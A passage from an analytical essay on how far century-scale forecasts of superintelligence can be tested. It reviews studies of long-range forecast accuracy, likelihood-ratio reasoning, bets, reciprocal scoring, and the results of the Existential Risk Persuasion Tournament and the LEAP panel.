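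She also reported that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. This finding is biased because she could measure the error only for events that had happened, and 187 of the 423 forecasts in her main analysis had no date of occurrence. Many of these concerned quantities, such as a growth rate, that turned out differently. But the measurement would also leave out some of the most over-optimistic forecasts, such as one of flying cars in every garage by 2010.

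Kurzweil's forecasts are a simpler test, because one person published them all in 1999. Karnofsky reports two assessments of them. Of the predictions for 2009, about as many were true or nearly true as false or nearly false. Of those for 2019, which had twice the lead time, the false ones outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one. Overall, Karnofsky concluded that Kurzweil expected too much too soon.

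The best-designed study of longer lead times is about politics rather than technology. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, scored probabilities that people had given in 1988 and 1997 for events over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The forecasts covered which countries would openly become nuclear powers and which borders would change. Specialists beat well-informed generalists at predicting nuclear proliferation and, according to *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock's reply to commentators, kept this advantage as far out as 25 years. They had no advantage at predicting border changes, where accuracy fell faster as the time span grew.

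So some things are predictable 25 years ahead, but the result is sensitive to individual events. The specialists' advantage grew when Tetlock and colleagues rescored the answers as if Iran had acquired a nuclear bomb before 2022, but vanished when they rescored them as if a nuclear war had occurred. They also chose subjects that change slowly and have a long history to learn from, and superintelligence has no such history. They acknowledge that the samples were small and that the forecasters had little time to think.

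People tend to underestimate how quickly small yearly risks add up, and this error matters more as the lead time grows. Someone who thinks an event is unlikely may give much the same probability for 5 years as for 25. If people make this mistake about superintelligence, their probabilities for the next few centuries will be too low, even if their estimates for the next decade are sound.

None of these studies has scored a forecast with a lead time of a century. The longest lead time in Mullins's sample is 36 years. Wise looked back up to 86 years, but at predictions in general rather than forecasts for a fixed date that far ahead. In 1997 Tetlock also asked for the chance of nuclear war within 50 and 100 years, but nobody can score the hundred-year answers until 2097 unless such a war happens first.

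## Why are century-scale forecasts hard to test, and what can count as evidence?

A forecast that superintelligence will arrive by 2300 could come true in any year before then, but nobody can show it wrong until 2300. In the meantime, evidence can only make it more or less likely. A decade without superintelligence is very weak evidence against the forecast, while progress towards it, or a lack of progress, can be much stronger evidence.

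People who make century-scale forecasts won't live to find out whether they were right. It takes about 100 questions to tell accurate forecasters from lucky ones, according to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, an article in the newsletter Telling the Future by a participant in the original superforecasting research. Superintelligence will arrive at most once, so even someone who lived to 2300 would have only one result to learn from. If they had given it a 78% chance and it didn't arrive, the forecast might still have been reasonable.

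Forecasters often predict one-off events by comparing them with similar ones, but they don't agree on what superintelligence resembles. Davidson's comparisons with earlier technologies and upheavals allowed widely different probabilities of AGI by 2320, and nobody can rerun history to see which comparison was best.

Century-scale forecasts are also hard to test because the standard for judging them isn't fixed. In the Cybernews poll, some researchers said that AGI already existed and others that it was impossible, although they all had access to the same evidence. The standard for superintelligence is even less stable because it compares machines with people, and people change. If the scientists of 2200 have better schooling, brain implants and AI assistants, they might not be far behind a machine that far surpasses anyone alive today.

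The conditions attached to these forecasts also make them hard to test. If 2300 comes without superintelligence, a forecaster who said "if innovation continues" can reply that innovation evidently didn't continue. One who said "absent defeaters" can look for a defeater, and there will be plenty of candidates in three centuries of history. At worst, "innovation continues" means that progress goes on until somebody builds a superintelligence, and then the forecast is empty because it can't fail.

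A forecaster can avoid this by defining the condition in advance and giving it its own probability. The condition might be that world spending on AI research, adjusted for inflation, never stays below its 2026 level for more than twenty years. If the forecaster gives this condition an 80% chance of holding, and gives superintelligence a 90% chance of arriving by 2300 if it holds, the overall chance of superintelligence by 2300 must be at least 72%. If the condition fails, the conditional forecast is void and doesn't count as correct.

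Conditional forecasts are also easy to misread as claims about causes. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) give the example of a forecaster who expects more deaths from an epidemic if the government requires masks, only because governments require masks when an epidemic is bad. Similarly, if innovation continues for three centuries, it may be because capable machines replaced a shrinking population of researchers. Superintelligence would then be very likely given continued innovation, but partly because machines had kept innovation going.

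### How little silence shows

Suppose an optimist puts the hazard rate for superintelligence at 5% a year, and a more cautious forecaster puts it at 0.5%. At a constant hazard rate *h*, the chance of seeing no arrival for *t* years is e^(−*ht*). After ten years without arrival, the likelihood ratio between the two views is

e^(−0.5) / e^(−0.05) = 0.61 / 0.95 ≈ 0.64

A ratio of 1 would favour neither of them. Someone who began by thinking they were equally likely to be right should still give the optimist a 39% chance. The same calculation works for a comparison between the cautious forecaster and a sceptic who thinks superintelligence will never come:

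| Years without arrival | 5% against 0.5% | 0.5% against never |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.11 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.61 |
| 300 | about 0.000001 | 0.22 |

Fifty years without superhuman machine intellect would be strong evidence against the optimist's forecast, but it would barely help us decide between the cautious forecaster and the sceptic. The cautious forecaster assumes a 0.5% chance each year, so it would take about 600 years without success for the odds to reach 20 to 1 in the sceptic's favour. The prediction "by 2300" would fail long before then, but the yearly estimate behind it would still be fairly plausible when it did.

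Even this exaggerates how much we can learn from the absence of superintelligence, because it assumes that the hazard is constant. Someone who expects superintelligence eventually but sees almost no chance of it before 2100 makes the same prediction for this century as the sceptic, so its absence until then would not favour either view.

### Why progress is better evidence

Suppose the cautious forecaster and the sceptic agree on a milestone, such as an AI system that completes a year-long research project without help by 2040. The cautious forecaster gives it a 60% chance and the sceptic 20%. If somebody builds such a system by then, the likelihood ratio is 3 in the cautious forecaster's favour. If nobody does, the ratio is 0.5, which is as much evidence for the sceptic as 139 years without superhuman machine intellect.

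These numbers are invented, and the method works only if the two sides disagree about how likely the milestone is. If machines can pass it without getting closer to general intelligence, the sceptic should also expect them to pass it, and their success is no evidence for either side. Chess was such a milestone, because Deep Blue beat Kasparov but could only play chess.

Treating a rising benchmark score as evidence for superintelligence assumes that the score reflects a general ability rather than practice on similar questions, and that a superintelligence would need that ability. Even if both assumptions are right, the hardest part of building one may be something no benchmark covers, so steady progress on the rest would be weak evidence of when it will arrive.

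### Fixing the definition

The Forecasting Research Institute fixed the standard in LEAP's AGI question at how well professionals performed in 2025, so it doesn't rise as people get better tools. A majority of the panel, rather than any one person, decides whether machines have met it.

This is an improvement over "human-level", but the panel of 2090 will have different members, who may read the same words differently. A similar question about superintelligence would also be difficult to write, because people who can check whether a machine does an accountant's job well may be unable to judge work far beyond their own.

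### Betting on a date

In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The $20,000 stake goes to the winner's chosen charity. The rules in Kurzweil (2002), *A wager on the Turing test*, are much stricter than the usual description of the test. Three judges each chat by text with one computer and three people, spending two hours with each, for a total of 24 hours of interviews. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must be at least as high as those of two of the three people.

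The rules also exclude people enhanced beyond the human level of 2001. Kurzweil and Kapor can change the rules only by agreement and for stated reasons, such as unfairness. This precision was useful in 2014, when a chatbot called Eugene Goostman supposedly passed a Turing test. Kurzweil posted a transcript and didn't claim victory. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he expected a long period of dubious claims. By August 2025, 525 people had answered *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor* (2020), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, and they put his chance of winning at 85%.

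The result will be better evidence about Kurzweil's forecast than about superintelligence. To pass the test, a machine has to imitate an ordinary person, which includes hiding anything it does better than people. If Kapor wins, a forecast for 2300 will be almost unaffected.

Bets also give people little reason to think hard about the distant future. A payout of $20,000 in 2300 is worth about $6 today to someone who could earn 3% a year elsewhere.

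### Asking forecasters to predict each other

*Reciprocal scoring* lets organisers reward forecasters without waiting for the answer. The organisers divide people with good track records into two separate groups and ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast. The closest predictions earn the largest prizes. If you expect the other group to try hard to find the truth, the best way to predict their median is to do the same.

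Karger and colleagues illustrate the risk of laziness with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who are asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling, and in each case nobody would gain by giving a different number. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the careful work, and expect careful work to lead everyone to the same number, they have to do it too in order to win.

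In an experiment on questions with known outcomes, people under reciprocal scoring were as accurate as people rewarded based on the outcomes. Both groups were more accurate than a control group with no reward for accuracy. Karger and colleagues also used the method to rank 13 American policies by their effect on deaths from COVID-19, a question nobody could settle directly.

Reciprocal scoring gives forecasters a reason to ignore private information that the other group is unlikely to have. Large groups reduce this problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%. But large groups don't protect against a shared mistake. If nearly all forecasters wrongly assume that progress will continue at a familiar pace, reciprocal scoring rewards those who assume it too.

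This is a serious problem for forecasts about superintelligence, because no past result could have corrected a shared mistake. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock hope that such methods will improve long-range judgement, but acknowledge that the gains may be limited to the next one to five years.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest trial of these methods, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and experts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. The participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win money for persuading others. The institute used reciprocal scoring for the long-range questions.

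The median expert gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance and the median superforecaster 1%, the institute reported in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. On AI, the participants had to say when Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, and when a single system would meet four tests. It would have to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer expert questions in many fields, solve programming problems of the kind set in job interviews, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in about 100 hours of play. Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, gives these medians:

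| | Superforecasters | All experts |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% |
| By 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% |
| By 2100 | 74.8% | 85% |
| One system passes all four tests | 2060 | 2046 |

The superforecasters therefore put the chance of a later date or never at about one in four. But only about 30 superforecasters and about a dozen experts answered the Bostrom question, and only five of those experts specialised in AI. The question also relies on Bostrom's own verdict, which is awkward for a deadline of 2100 because he would be 127 by then.

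A survey after the tournament showed how unreliable these numbers were. When asked about AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour fully, or to transform the world as profoundly, the median superforecaster gave it only a 13% chance by 2070, whereas the answers about Bostrom suggest something closer to 40%. The median superforecaster also gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would do so before 2100, which is inconsistent because the longer period includes the shorter one.

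Few people changed their minds after four months of argument. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest this is because people look for evidence that confirms their views when the result is unlikely to embarrass them. They found that the people most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because someone could reasonably expect low risk over the next decade and high risk over the following century.

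By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those answers with the forecasts. The experts and the superforecasters had both badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, an AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, the experts gave the actual results an average probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%.

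In climate technology, by contrast, progress was slower than forecast. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on carbon removal. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

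Individually, the forecasters didn't beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. Combining their answers helped a lot, but the combined forecasts were still not clearly better than extending the trend. Many of the questions were about things that change slowly or rarely happen, which suits simple rules.

The accuracy of participants' forecasts for 2025 had almost no correlation with how worried they were about risk by 2100. Accuracy was measured on only 38 questions, and it takes about 100 to identify skill, so the analysis could have missed a real connection. But for now, a good short-term record is no reason to prefer one side's long-range view. The next large set of questions comes due in 2030.

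### How LEAP's forecasts have fared

LEAP will produce results sooner, because its experts answer new questions every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a way to replace bold claims about AI with forecasts that can be proved wrong. The experts disagree sharply on some questions. The most optimistic quarter expect drugs discovered with AI to earn most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, while the least optimistic quarter expect less than 10%, so at least one of these groups will be wrong.

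So far, AI has moved faster than the panel expected on several questions:

- In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, as the institute noted in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.
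- Earlier in 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath by 2030. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on the harder fourth tier suggests that this forecast was about four years too slow.
- In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a task AI would complete with 80% success, on METR's measure, by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours. METR credited Claude Mythos Preview with 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey had even closed.

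The programming result, in which GPT-5.2 solved five problems, is less dramatic than it looks. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems and that earlier models had together already solved three of them.

The forecasting mistakes found so far are also a biased sample. A forecast for 2030 can turn out to be too slow in 2026, but nobody can show that it was too fast until 2030. Forecasts for 2025 give a more balanced picture because they have all come due. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast from a survey of about 400 people was roughly right on benchmarks and too low on AI companies' revenue. On one programming benchmark, forecasters expected scores close to 90%, but the best systems finished nearer 80%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

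In that survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted benchmarks about as well as those who expected it later. This result bears more directly on dates than the tournament's comparison with views on risk, but it is similarly discouraging, since someone could be right about next year's benchmarks and still be wrong by a century about when superintelligence will arrive.

### What should change a century-scale forecast

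If algorithmic progress sped up while spending on computing stayed flat, that would be a strong reason to expect superintelligence sooner. It would suggest that AI systems were speeding up the research, not just benefiting from more chips. Success on long projects that no computer can score would also be stronger evidence than another perfect score on a mathematics test. If LEAP's panel agreed that AGI existed, the remaining uncertainty would mostly be about the step from human level to superintelligence.

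A long plateau after human-level AI would be surprisingly informative. Researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave a 60% chance that vastly better machines would follow high-level machine intelligence within thirty years. If thirty years passed without them, the likelihood ratio between that view and "never" would be 0.4. Thirty years without human-level AI, assuming a 0.5% chance of its arrival each year, would give a ratio of 0.86, which is weaker evidence because it is closer to 1.

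Hadshar lists the reasons XPT participants gave for expecting a longer wait. People can watch for several of them, such as a shortage of training data, the failure of larger models to keep improving, and deliberate slowdowns. To tell whether a slowdown will delay superintelligence or prevent it, researchers would need to measure how the slowdown develops. On both of the fading paths calculated earlier, the growth rate halves in the first 25 years. After 50 years, it is a quarter of its starting value on the path where superintelligence never arrives and a third on the path where it does. Distinguishing the two would take decades of good data, but far less time than waiting to see whether superintelligence arrives.

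Some discoveries could undermine the forecast. Researchers might copy every known detail of a fly's brain, rule out measurement errors, and find that the emulation still didn't behave like a fly. That would remove much of the support for Chalmers's argument from emulation, though not for machine learning. A proof that no feasible method can produce human-like behaviour would be more damaging, if it applied to the behaviour people actually show and not just to the worst case.

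A lasting worldwide ban could also overturn the forecast, and people could learn something about how durable the ban was before 2300. A ban with a 0.1% yearly chance of lapsing is about two and a half times as likely to survive its first century as one with a 1% chance, so surviving that long would be some evidence of durability.
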